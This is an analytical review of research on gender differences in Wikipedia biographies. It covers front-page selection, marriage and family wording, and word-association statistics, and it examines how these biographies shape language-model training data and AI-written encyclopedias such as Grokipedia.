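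That doesn't show that the volunteers favoured women. The "Did you know" section presents new and recently improved articles, and women are a larger share of new biographies (28% in 2025) than of old ones. If most of the 22,075 came from that section, 29% might be close to what gender-blind selection would produce. The fair benchmark would be much lower for "On this day", which draws on all of history.

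Ferran-Ferrer and colleagues also say that the gap has not narrowed, because men outnumbered women by 630 in 2017 and by 1,191 in 2022. This difference grows when the front page links to more biographies, even if the proportions stay the same. If women made up 29% of the biographies in both years, the gap would be 630 with about 1,500 biographies and 1,191 with about 2,850. The total probably did grow, since the number of women rose from 317 in 2014 to 1,035 in 2021.

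Women were 18.13% of the 849 biographies in the Spanish sample, but this is not directly comparable with the English 29%. The Spanish edition has no archive of its front pages, so the researchers used articles that editors had rated "good" or "featured". These ratings favour long, finished articles, and the Spanish edition has no equivalent of "Did you know". In the data of Wagner and colleagues (2016), women were 18.2% of the Spanish edition's biographies in 2014, almost the same as their share of the sample, although the share in the whole edition may have risen since.

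The guidelines that Ferran-Ferrer and colleagues analysed mostly concern an article's quality rather than its subject's importance. An article of the day must already have the "featured" rating, so a gender gap could arise when editors write the article, when they rate it or when they pick it for the day. Researchers could test the last step by comparing women's share of the chosen articles with their share of the available featured biographies. The guideline for one section, the Spanish "On this day", explicitly mentions gender, saying that when candidates are otherwise equal, "preference is given to women, little known countries, unusual professions".

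## The words used about women and men

A woman's biography can be as long as a man's and as easy to reach, yet describe her differently. Researchers test for this by counting how often certain words appear, either in whole articles or in the summary that opens each one. Most have found that women's biographies mention marriage and family more often than men's. It is less clear how much of that difference would remain if the women and men being compared had similar careers.

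### Scoring a word

A word association score measures how much more often a word appears in one gender's biographies. Graells-Garrido and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(gender, word) = log [ share of biographies that are about that gender and contain the word ÷ (share about that gender × share containing the word) ]

The score equals the logarithm of the ratio of a word's rate in one gender's biographies to its rate in all biographies. A score of zero means the word is as common in that gender's biographies as in all biographies.

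In 2014, the word "won" appeared in 13.0% of women's summaries and 8.7% of men's. Women were the subjects of 15.5% of the biographies, so the overall rate was 0.155 × 13.0% + 0.845 × 8.7%, or 9.4%. The score is the natural log of each group's rate divided by the overall rate, which is about +0.33 for women and −0.07 for men.

Both scores describe the same difference, but the men's score is much closer to zero because most of the biographies are about men, so their summaries largely determine the overall rate. A word found only in men's summaries would score +0.17 for men, while one found only in women's would score +1.86 for women. Scores for women's words therefore can't be compared with scores for men's.

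PMI also exaggerates how strongly rare words are associated with one gender. A misspelling that appeared in only one summary, a woman's, would get the maximum score of 1.86. To avoid this, Graells-Garrido and colleagues kept only words that appeared in at least 1% of women's or men's summaries.

Log-odds give one number per word instead of two. The odds of finding "won" in a woman's summary are 13.0 to 87.0, or 0.149, and in a man's 8.7 to 91.3, or 0.095. The first is 1.57 times the second, and the logarithm of 1.57 is 0.45. A positive number means that a word is typical of women, and a negative number that it is typical of men. When calculating log-odds, researchers usually count every use of a word, so an article that repeats "husband" ten times counts ten times. Field and colleagues used a version that starts from the assumption that women's and men's articles use each word equally often,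 and departs from it only as far as the counts justify. This keeps rare words off the top of the list.

Not every high-scoring word is informative. The 15 words most typical of men in the 2014 summaries include "played" and "football", but also "John" and "William". The women's list includes "actress", "her husband" and "first woman". The Finkbeiner test, an informal checklist for articles about women in science, counts "first woman" against an article because it draws attention to the subject's gender. But being the first woman to do something can also be why she is notable.

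### Marriage and divorce

The early evidence on marriage comes from *Unsupervised Discovery of Biographical Structure from Text*, by Bamman and Smith (2014). Their program sorted the events in 242,970 English biographies into 500 types, based on the words used and the person's age at the time. Women were 14.8% of the people, but 39.4% of those in the type whose most common words were "divorce" and "marriage". Bamman and Smith then checked this result by counting the words directly.

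| Biographies that contain | Women's | Men's | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Married", "marriage" or similar | 25.7% | 14.5% | 1.8 |
| "Divorced", "divorce" or similar | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.7 |

Wagner and colleagues (2015) compared the full text of articles on people from their lists of notable figures. In English, "husband" was 9.2 times as typical of women's articles as of men's, and "divorced" was 4.4 times as typical. "Baseball" was 11.5 times as typical of men's articles. Native speakers sorted the 150 words most typical of each gender in six languages. Between 23% and 32% of the women's words concerned gender, romantic relationships or family, compared with 0 to 4% of the men's.

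"Husband" is weak evidence of emphasis, because it would appear mostly in women's biographies, and "wife" mostly in men's, even if editors named every spouse of every person. Words that fit either gender are better evidence, and several of them were strongly associated with women: "wedding" (4.3), "marriage" (3.8), "baby" (3.7), "child" (3.0) and "divorced". "Baseball", like the other sports words, mostly reflects occupation.

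Wagner and colleagues also misread their ratios. They write that an article mentioning divorce is 4.4 times more likely to be about a woman than a man, but women were only 11.6% of the people on their largest list. If 1% of men's articles and 4.4% of women's mentioned divorce, then among 1,000 people, about nine men's articles and five women's would mention it. An article mentioning divorce would still be more likely to be about a man. Bamman and Smith likewise found that 38.8% of the biographies mentioning divorce were women's.

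Occupation could explain much of the gap in how often women's and men's biographies mention marriage. Among the artists and athletes on Wikipedia in 2014, 54% of the women were artists, compared with 26% of the men. If editors mentioned marriage in 45% of artists' biographies and 5% of athletes', regardless of gender, it would appear in 27% of the women's biographies and 15% of the men's. Those shares are close to what Bamman and Smith found.

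The divorce gap is harder to explain this way. Even if editors mentioned divorce only in artists' biographies, women's biographies overall would mention it 2.1 times as often as men's, not 3.7 times. Some of the remaining gap may arise because newspapers probably cover a film star's divorce more than a sculptor's, and because the women on Wikipedia were born later on average, in periods when divorce was more common.

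### The spouse field

Graells-Garrido and colleagues found a spouse field in the infoboxes of 6.86% of women and 1.56% of men, a ratio of 4.4. They considered whether artists might be more likely than athletes to marry someone notable, but noted that the biographies with a spouse field were most often in neither group. Even if no athlete had a spouse field, leaving out all the athletes would raise the figures to 7.8% for women and 2.0% for men, so sport can't explain much of the gap.

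The larger number of men on Wikipedia better explains why a higher percentage of women had a named spouse. In absolute numbers, more men than women had one, about 11,800 compared with 9,500. Suppose that editors named a spouse only when both spouses had a biography, and always did so for both. Each marriage between a woman and a man would then add one woman and one man to the count. Because there were 5.4 times as many men as women, the women's percentage would be 5.4 times the men's, even though editors had treated every couple alike. The actual ratio is lower.

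This doesn't prove that editors were even-handed, because some infoboxes name a spouse who has no article. Those cases are worth counting, because if editors named husbands without articles at a higher rate than wives without articles, the number of notable couples could not explain the difference.

Wagner and colleagues (2016) split the same data by year of birth and reported that the spouse gap was significant only for people born since 1900. Their percentages for the two periods seem to have the wrong denominator. Taken literally, only 16% of men born before 1900 had a year of death in their infobox data, though all of them are dead. The figure makes sense as a share of all men on Wikipedia, of whom 16.4% were born before 1900. Dividing by the right group gives these results:

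| Spouse named in the infobox | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born before 1900 | 20% | 2.7% | 7.5 |
| Born since 1900 | 6.3% | 1.5% | 4.3 |

The gap is therefore larger for the earlier period. Many of the earlier women were probably queens and noblewomen, whose marriages were political events. The same correction removes the apparent gap in death dates among people born before 1900, which the researchers had attributed to poorer records of women's lives. About 94% of the women and 93% of the men had a death date.

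### Comparing people with similar careers

Field and colleagues paired each woman with a similar man and compared the words most typical of each gender before and after the pairing.

| | Most typical of men | Most typical of women |
|---|---|---|
| Before matching | he, his, season, him, League, club | her, she, women, actress, husband |
| After matching | he, his, him, himself, wife, Men | her, she, women, husband, female |

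Matching removed the sports words from the top of the men's list, which confirms that they reflected occupation. Sports words remained further down both lists, such as "NBA" for men and "WTA" (women's professional tennis) for women. "Wife" appeared on the men's list only after matching, while "husband" was on the women's list before and after.

"Wife" and "husband" would appear on opposite lists even if 30 of every 100 articles about women mentioned a husband and only 15 of every 100 articles about men mentioned a wife, because each word is so rare in articles about the other gender. The lists settle the question about sport but not the one about family, since they don't show whether editors mention husbands and wives equally often.

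"Personal Life" sections could have helped, since they don't depend on gendered words. When discussing them, Field and colleagues give figures for transgender women (7.3% of the article, against 1.9% for similar men) and non-binary people, but not for cisgender women.

Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés ran a fairer test using their occupation-balanced summaries. They replaced gendered words with neutral ones, so that "actor" and "actress" became the same word. Their program then guessed each person's gender based on which of 132 common nouns and adjectives appeared in the summary. "Marriage" was the second-strongest sign that the person was a woman, and "spouse" and "child" also pointed to women. This is the best evidence that editors stress family more for women than for men in the same occupation.

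The size of the effect remains unclear. The program identified a person's gender correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but it relied partly on words for occupations, such as "model" and "footballer". The weights of individual words are also hard to interpret. "Midfielder" counted as a sign of a woman, even though it was more common in men's summaries, because its weight partly offset those of "football" and "footballer", which already counted as signs of a man.

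### Life events in the wrong section

Editors can also give marriage more weight by where they put it. In 1930 the actress Loretta Young, aged 17, eloped with the actor Grant Withers. The marriage was under "Career" in her biography and under "Personal Life" in his. Sun and Peng (2021) used this example to introduce *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, a study of the events in 4,425 "Career" and 3,429 "Personal Life" sections. They compared equal numbers of women and men in each of eight occupations.

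Their software picked out the words that denote events. For each event, they divided its count by the count of all other events, separately for women and men, and compared the two results. These are the top five events on each side for four of the occupations:

| Occupation | Typical of women's "Career" sections | Typical of men's "Career" sections |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | divorce, marriage, involve, organize, wedding | argue, election, protest, rise, shoot |
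| Actors | divorce, wedding, guest, name, commit | support, arrest, war, sue, trial |
| Dancers | married, marriage, depart, arrive, organize | drop, team, choreograph, explore, break |
| Chefs | hire, meet, debut, eliminate, sign | include, focus, explore, award, raise |

Weddings, marriages or divorces were among women's top five events in five of the eight occupations, and among men's in none. The software that detected the events probably did not cause this difference. Sun and Peng took sentences in which it had found an event and swapped in 50 female and 50 male names. The software usually performed equally well on both, and they adjusted the counts for the exceptions.

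However, the software doesn't distinguish events in an actor's life from events in the plots described in their "Career" section. Some of the weddings and divorces in actresses' sections may belong to characters they played, as may some of the arrests, wars and trials in the men's. A language model could sort these cases, but researchers would have to check a sample of its answers separately for women and men.

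Sun and Peng conclude that Wikipedia mixes personal life into women's careers "but not for males", a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They give ranked lists rather than rates, so the top event could be 1.5 or 15 times as common for women as for men. They also found that the events typical of one gender were still among the most frequent 40% for the other, so men's "Career" sections mention events typical of women's too.

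Their claim that men's professional achievements spill over into "Personal Life" sections has less support. Among men, only dancers had "award" in their top five events in those sections. Male chefs' top five included "birth" and "divorce".

### Adjectives

Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés also trained a version of their program on adjectives alone. It guessed gender correctly for 54.6% of summaries, compared with 50% by chance. This version used only 114 common adjectives, so one with a larger vocabulary might do better.

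The adjectives most strongly associated with women were "beautiful", "profit", "cross", "creative" and "romantic", and those most strongly associated with men were "offensive", "certain", "hard", "defensive" and "diplomatic". The researchers conclude, using a lexicon that rates words as positive or negative, that editors describe women with positive, strongly subjective adjectives and men with mostly negative, weakly subjective ones.

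Several of these words probably aren't judgements. "Offensive" and "defensive" describe positions in American football, "profit" may come from "non-profit", and "romantic" may describe comedies or novels. The lexicon still counts "offensive" as negative. Across all the adjectives in the summaries, the proportions of positive, negative, strong and weak ones were very similar for women and men. That comparison is better evidence about tone than ten selected words.

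### Abstract praise and blame

Wagner and colleagues (2016) tested a theory from social psychology called linguistic intergroup bias. According to this theory, people describe their own group's successes in abstract terms, as lasting qualities ("he is a brilliant pianist"), and its failures as single events ("he played badly that night"), and do the reverse for outsiders. Because most Wikipedia editors are men, the theory predicts more abstract praise for men and more abstract criticism for women.

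The researchers treated adjectives as the most abstract type of word. They used a lexicon to find the positive and negative words in each summary, then calculated the percentage of adjectives in each group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words that are adjectives | 27.96% | 25.53% |
| Negative words that are adjectives | 13.47% | 13.69% |

Both differences go in the predicted direction but are very small. They measure 0.04 and 0.005 on a scale where statisticians call 0.1 a small effect. The gap in criticism is about one extra adjective in every 450 negative words.

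The differences remained when Wagner and colleagues controlled for profession and century of birth in about 50,000 long summaries. Adjectives made up about 2 percentage points less of the positive words about women than about men, and about 1 point more of the negative words. Some professions made a much larger difference. For judges, the adjective share of positive words was 17 points below that of the baseline profession.

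The measure can also change for reasons unrelated to abstract praise. Suppose a set of men's summaries has 100 positive words, 28 of them adjectives. A set of women's summaries has the same 100 words plus ten positive verbs and nouns about winning prizes. Adjectives then make up 25.5% of the women's positive words, almost exactly the published figure, although editors used abstract praise just as often for the women and mentioned more of their successes. "Won" was more common in women's summaries than in men's.

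The researchers also didn't know who wrote each summary. The theory is about how people describe insiders and outsiders, so it predicts the opposite pattern from female editors, unless women can also expect less of other women, as Wagner and colleagues suggest. Without knowing the editors' gender, the researchers can't conclude from the small gap that editors favour their own group.

### Summaries and full articles

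A Wikipedia summary should explain why a person is notable. A marriage mentioned there matters more than one mentioned near the end of the article, so researchers often study summaries alone.

Family words appear to be less prominent in summaries than in full articles, though the samples differ, so the comparison is rough. In full articles in English and five other languages, at least 23% of the 150 words most typical of women concerned gender, relationships or family. In English summaries, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found that such words made up 15% of the top 200 terms for women born before 1900 and 9.5% for women born since, compared with 2% and 3% for men. They also report that the gap for people born since 1900 was not significant, but their test again seems to use percentages instead of counts. With the actual counts, 19 of the women's 200 terms and 6 of the men's, chance would rarely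 produce so large a gap.

These shares measure how many different family words are typical of women, not how often editors use them. The rates Graells-Garrido and colleagues report for single words in summaries are more mixed.

| Word | Women's summaries | Men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| "Daughter" (women), "son" (men) | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| "Family" | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| "Father" | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| "Children" | 4.5% | 1.8% |

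Editors seem to identify women as somebody's daughter about as often as they identify men as somebody's son, although both words can also refer to the person's own children. The largest gap between women's and men's biographies is in the use of "children", but some of that gap may come from biographies of children's book writers.

Graells-Garrido and colleagues also used a standard dictionary to sort words into 20 categories. In summaries, only two categories differed significantly between women and men. Words about sex were more common for women, and words about thinking were more common for men. The researchers connect this to the feminist idea of objectification (treating a person as a thing without thoughts or feelings), but the words in these categories give that interpretation little support. The most common "thinking" words were "became", "known" and "made". The most common "sexual"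 word was "love", which appeared in 1.9% of women's summaries and 0.8% of men's, and may often come from film and song titles.

For full articles, they measured burstiness, the average number of times a word appears in the articles that contain it. A word used 200 times across 100 articles has a burstiness of 2. Sexual words no longer differed between women's and men's articles. Words about thinking and work were slightly more bursty for men. The typical work word appeared 1.23 times in the men's articles that contained it and 1.20 times in the women's. Family words didn't differ significantly, so the emphasis on family seems to come more from how many women's articles mention it than from how often each article does.

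The 2015 study led by Wagner leaves open whether editors or the media they rely on introduced the differences in wording. The 2016 study, also led by Wagner, attributes them to editors, because Wikipedia expects editors to write in their own words. But editors must also keep to what their sources report, so an editor who paraphrases ten newspaper profiles that all discuss an actress's divorce will probably mention the divorce. Comparing each biography with the publications it cites would show whether editors increase, repeat or reduce the emphasis on family.

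## Wikipedia biographies as training text for language models

The wording of Wikipedia's biographies can also affect people who never open Wikipedia, because developers train language models on its text. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so it can pick up patterns in the text. What it learns from the biographies depends partly on their share of the training text and partly on what remains of the articles after developers convert them to plain text.

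### How much of the training text comes from Wikipedia

The companies behind the best-known models don't publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text used to train its Olmo models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 2.51 billion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the main stage of training, or 0.04%. Ordinary web pages supplied 76%. *SwaFlow* (2026) recounts the same mix with a different tokenizer and also puts English Wikipedia at 0.04%.

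Biographies of women make up a much smaller share of the training text still. English Wikipedia had about 400,000 of them at the end of 2024, and the Olmo team started from 6.67 million Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents. If the women's biographies were of average length, they supplied about one token in 40,000.

Wikipedia makes up a larger share of smaller training mixes because its size hardly changes. The small English models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) and the Brazilian Portuguese model in *Manacá-1B* (2026) were trained on far less other text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) used only openly licensed text and repeated the Wikipedia material six times.

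| Training mix | Text from Wikipedia and related sites | All text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 2.51 billion tokens | 5.93 trillion | 0.04% |
| *Manacá-1B* | 0.6 billion (Portuguese edition) | 20.1 billion | 3.1% |
| *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | 3.62 billion | 59.85 billion | 6.0% |
| Kandpal and colleagues | 86.1 billion, counting repeats | 999.3 billion | 8.6% |

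The 8.6% figure overstates the share of encyclopedia articles because it covers eight English-language wikis, including a dictionary and a news site, as well as the talk pages where editors discuss changes. One pass through this text is about 14 billion tokens, while the Olmo team's whole pool of Wikipedia and Wikibooks text was 3.7 billion, so articles may be only about a quarter of the total.

These shares also leave out the last stages of training, when developers often use more of their best text. Kandpal and colleagues drew 15% of their final-stage training text from Wikipedia and its sister sites.

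### What survives in plain text

Kandpal and colleagues took the latest version of each page as of March 2025, converted the markup to plain text and dropped very short documents. The conversion removes links but keeps the words they were attached to, so the imbalance in links between women's and men's biographies can reach a model only through the names in the text. In Krivaa and Coscia's network of people from 1750 to 1950, the linked person's name appeared in the main text for only 22% of links, so most of those links would be mostly lost in the plain text.

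A language model trained on Wikipedia biographies has fewer women than men to learn about. Yunus, Chen and Demartini (2025), in *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time*, put women's share of biographies at around 17%, a little below the 20% that Women in Red counted at about the same time. A model may have almost no text about a little-known woman who has no article.

The amount of text about women is the number of their articles multiplied by the raw mean length. In the 2014 data, women's and men's articles had almost the same raw mean length, so if women have 20% of the biographies, they have about 20% of the words. The 16% gap that Field and colleagues found between women and matched men doesn't suit this calculation, because it leaves out men who resemble none of the women, and a model also trains on those men's articles. Using that gap would give about 17%.

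### Raw or matched figures

Training pushes a language model to give each possible next token the probability it has in the training text. If "the footballer said that" is followed by "he" in 950 of 1,000 cases and by "she" in the other 50, the best prediction is 95% "he" and 5% "she". That prediction is the same whether editors neglected female footballers or fewer of them met the notability test.

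Uncontrolled word statistics, including their sports terms, describe a model's training text better than matched statistics do. Matched statistics are more useful for measuring whether editors treat comparable people differently. A researcher who wants to know why a model associates football with men shouldn't control for occupation, because occupation explains most of the association.

Matched figures still matter when a prompt supplies the occupation. In the earlier example of artists and athletes, marriage came up in more of the women's biographies only because more of the women were artists. If a prompt gives only the person's gender, a model that has learned those frequencies will predict a mention of marriage more often for a woman. If the prompt also says that the person is an artist, the model will predict it equally often for a woman and a man. If a difference between female and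 male artists remained, it would be the kind that matching is meant to find.

Models don't exactly copy the frequencies in their training text. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation systems, which often have to choose between a masculine and a feminine word. Their training text leaned clearly towards masculine forms, but none of the systems closely followed its pattern for individual terms. These systems also use the speaker's voice as input, so they are only a rough guide to models that write biographies.

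### Word embeddings from successive copies of Wikipedia

The most direct study of what a program learns from Wikipedia is *Is Wikipedia succeeding in reducing gender bias?* (Schmahl, Viering and colleagues, 2020). It trained word embeddings, now an old kind of model, separately on 11 copies of the encyclopedia made between 2006 and 2020. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

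They then used the Word Embedding Association Test. It measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score for a word is

score = average similarity to ten male words − average similarity to ten female words

The male words include "he", "son" and "uncle", and the female words "she", "daughter" and "aunt". A negative score means a word is closer to the female words. In the 2020 copy, "children" scored −0.12, "marriage" and "wedding" −0.10 each, "family" −0.02 and "cousins" about zero. A category's score is the average of its eight words' scores, which was −0.06 for family.

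A trend in these scores can be misleading because the vectors of unrelated words also drift. Schmahl and colleagues therefore compared each category's trend with the trends of 1,000 random sets of words.

| Category | Score in 2008 | Score in 2020 | Chance of such a trend if there were no real change | Chance of such a trend in a random word set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.1% | 25.5% |
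| Career | 0.05 | 0.04 | 20.7% | 63.3% |
| Science | about 0 | −0.01 | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Arts | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.1% | 2.4% |

Only the arts words moved more than random words usually do, and they moved further towards the female side. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that bias was decreasing for science and family.

Male words appeared in many more articles than female words, yet random words were on average almost equally close to both. Having more biographies of men evidently doesn't bring the vocabulary as a whole closer to male words. Science words were slightly closer to the female words, although women were fewer than 15% of the scientists with biographies. Schmahl and colleagues suggest that editors write "female scientist" for a woman and just "scientist" for a man, so the word is linked to women more often than the number of women scientists would predict. If so, a bias score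 near zero doesn't mean that the text treats women and men alike.

The embeddings were trained on all of Wikipedia, so the scores also reflect articles on novels, films and history. Word2vec, the program that produced them, gives each word the same vector in every context, whereas current language models adjust a word's representation to the words around it.

### Writing women's biographies from web sources

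Developers can also have a model write from sources it looks up, but then the unequal press coverage of women and men affects the model's articles as well as the editors'. Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, trained a system on 677,085 biographies paired with web pages. The system received a person's name and occupation, picked out relevant sentences from a web search that excluded Wikipedia, and wrote the article one section at a time.

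The model was tested on 1,527 biographies of women and on a general set of biographies. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the real article's wording the generated text reproduces in the same order.

| Test set | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| General set | 21.8 |
| Women in science | 19.7 |
| Women (general list) | 19.3 |
| Women in Asia | 18.4 |
| Women in Africa | 17.3 |

The web pages contained 39.8% of the words in the general biographies but only 24.9% of those in the women's, which probably explains much of the gap. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gender. The general set includes women, so a comparison with men alone would probably show a somewhat larger gap. However, differences in occupation and region may have widened the gap. More than half of the women were scientists and a fifth were from the Asian and African lists, and the researchers did not match them with men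 of similar occupation or region, who might also have had sources with little information.

The system was also unreliable for all subjects. Human reviewers found that 68% of the information in its sections was not in the Wikipedia article, and they could verify only 17% of this added information from the web pages. Fan and Gardent advised against using any text generator on Wikipedia. Models have improved greatly since 2022, but a lack of published sources, such as newspaper profiles, still limits what they can cite.

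More recent evidence suggests that a model's instructions can matter more than its defaults. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote essays about the subjects of biographies, 400 about men and 400 about women for each type of prompt. A classifier then counted the sentences that showed the person as an active agent. With a neutral prompt, the average share of such sentences was 61.0% for men and 59.1% for women, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With a prompt containing biased cues, it was 63.1% for men and 28.8% for women.

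### Encyclopedias written by AI

AI has been used to write whole encyclopedias since 2025. The best known is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk released in October 2025. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that its articles were much longer than Wikipedia's but that much of their content was highly derivative of Wikipedia. Grokipedia had rewritten Wikipedia's highest-quality articles the most, with a tilt towards biographies, politics, society and history. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes a study of nearly 18,000 pairs of articles, which also found that many Grokipedia articles closely resembled their Wikipedia counterparts, while a substantial subset did not.

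The research reviewed in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) covers similarity, length, citations and political leaning, but seems to include no comparison of women's and men's biographies. Such a comparison would be easy because each Grokipedia article can be paired with the Wikipedia article on the same person. A researcher could check whether the rewriting lengthened men's articles more than women's, or added or removed mentions of marriage. Because each pair covers one person, differences in occupation could not produce a gap unless the model rewrote articles on some occupations differently.

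Grokipedia is a poor guide to what a model learned in training, because it may only be rewording a page it retrieved. *LLMpedia* (2026) calls this the "retrieval trap" and presents an encyclopedia that a model writes entirely from memory. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the project, reports that the encyclopedia has about 1.3 million pages, most of them unchecked. Researchers could use these pages to compare the share of women among the people a model remembers with the share among Wikipedia's biographies.

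GPTKB is a database of facts that researchers extracted from a frontier model by asking it questions. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) reports that 196,000 GPTKB entries give a person's gender as female and 168,000 give it as male. Wikidata has about five men for every woman, so GPTKB seems to include a far larger share of women than the model's sources would suggest.

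But the model stated a gender for only about 22% of the people. If those 364,000 entries are 22% of the total, the database has about 1.65 million people. Women could be just 17% of them, as on Wikipedia, if the model stated the gender of 70% of the women and 12% of the men, which would be the "female scientist" pattern again. The same problem affects the figures by occupation, such as 39.5 female nurses for every male one. A better count would infer each person's gender from other information, such as the pronouns the model uses.

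### Tracing an association to Wikipedia

Schmahl and colleagues trained their program only on Wikipedia, so the associations they measured must come from there. They did not trace them to particular articles, but pointed to a 2019 method by Brunet and colleagues for finding the documents that most influence such scores. They also note that earlier researchers had found gender associations in the same four categories in embeddings trained on Google News, Google Books and general web pages, so a model trained without Wikipedia would probably learn much the same associations.

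No study of large language models seems to have separated Wikipedia's contribution from that of the rest of the training text. Kandpal and colleagues describe attributing a model's predictions to particular training data as an active area of research. Wikipedia's share of the tokens doesn't measure its contribution, because other websites copy and paraphrase its biographies, and a developer who collects those pages, or Grokipedia's, will count them as ordinary web text.

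A direct test would be to train the same model with and without Wikipedia's biographies and compare its gender associations. Kandpal and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for a different source, a collection of question-and-answer and similar datasets. They used small models and 28 billion tokens, and compared scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests. A third model could be trained on the biographies with every subject's gender swapped, to show whether the wording matters or only the extra text. An effect might be visible at the 3% to 9% shares found in small research mixes, but at 0.04% it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.
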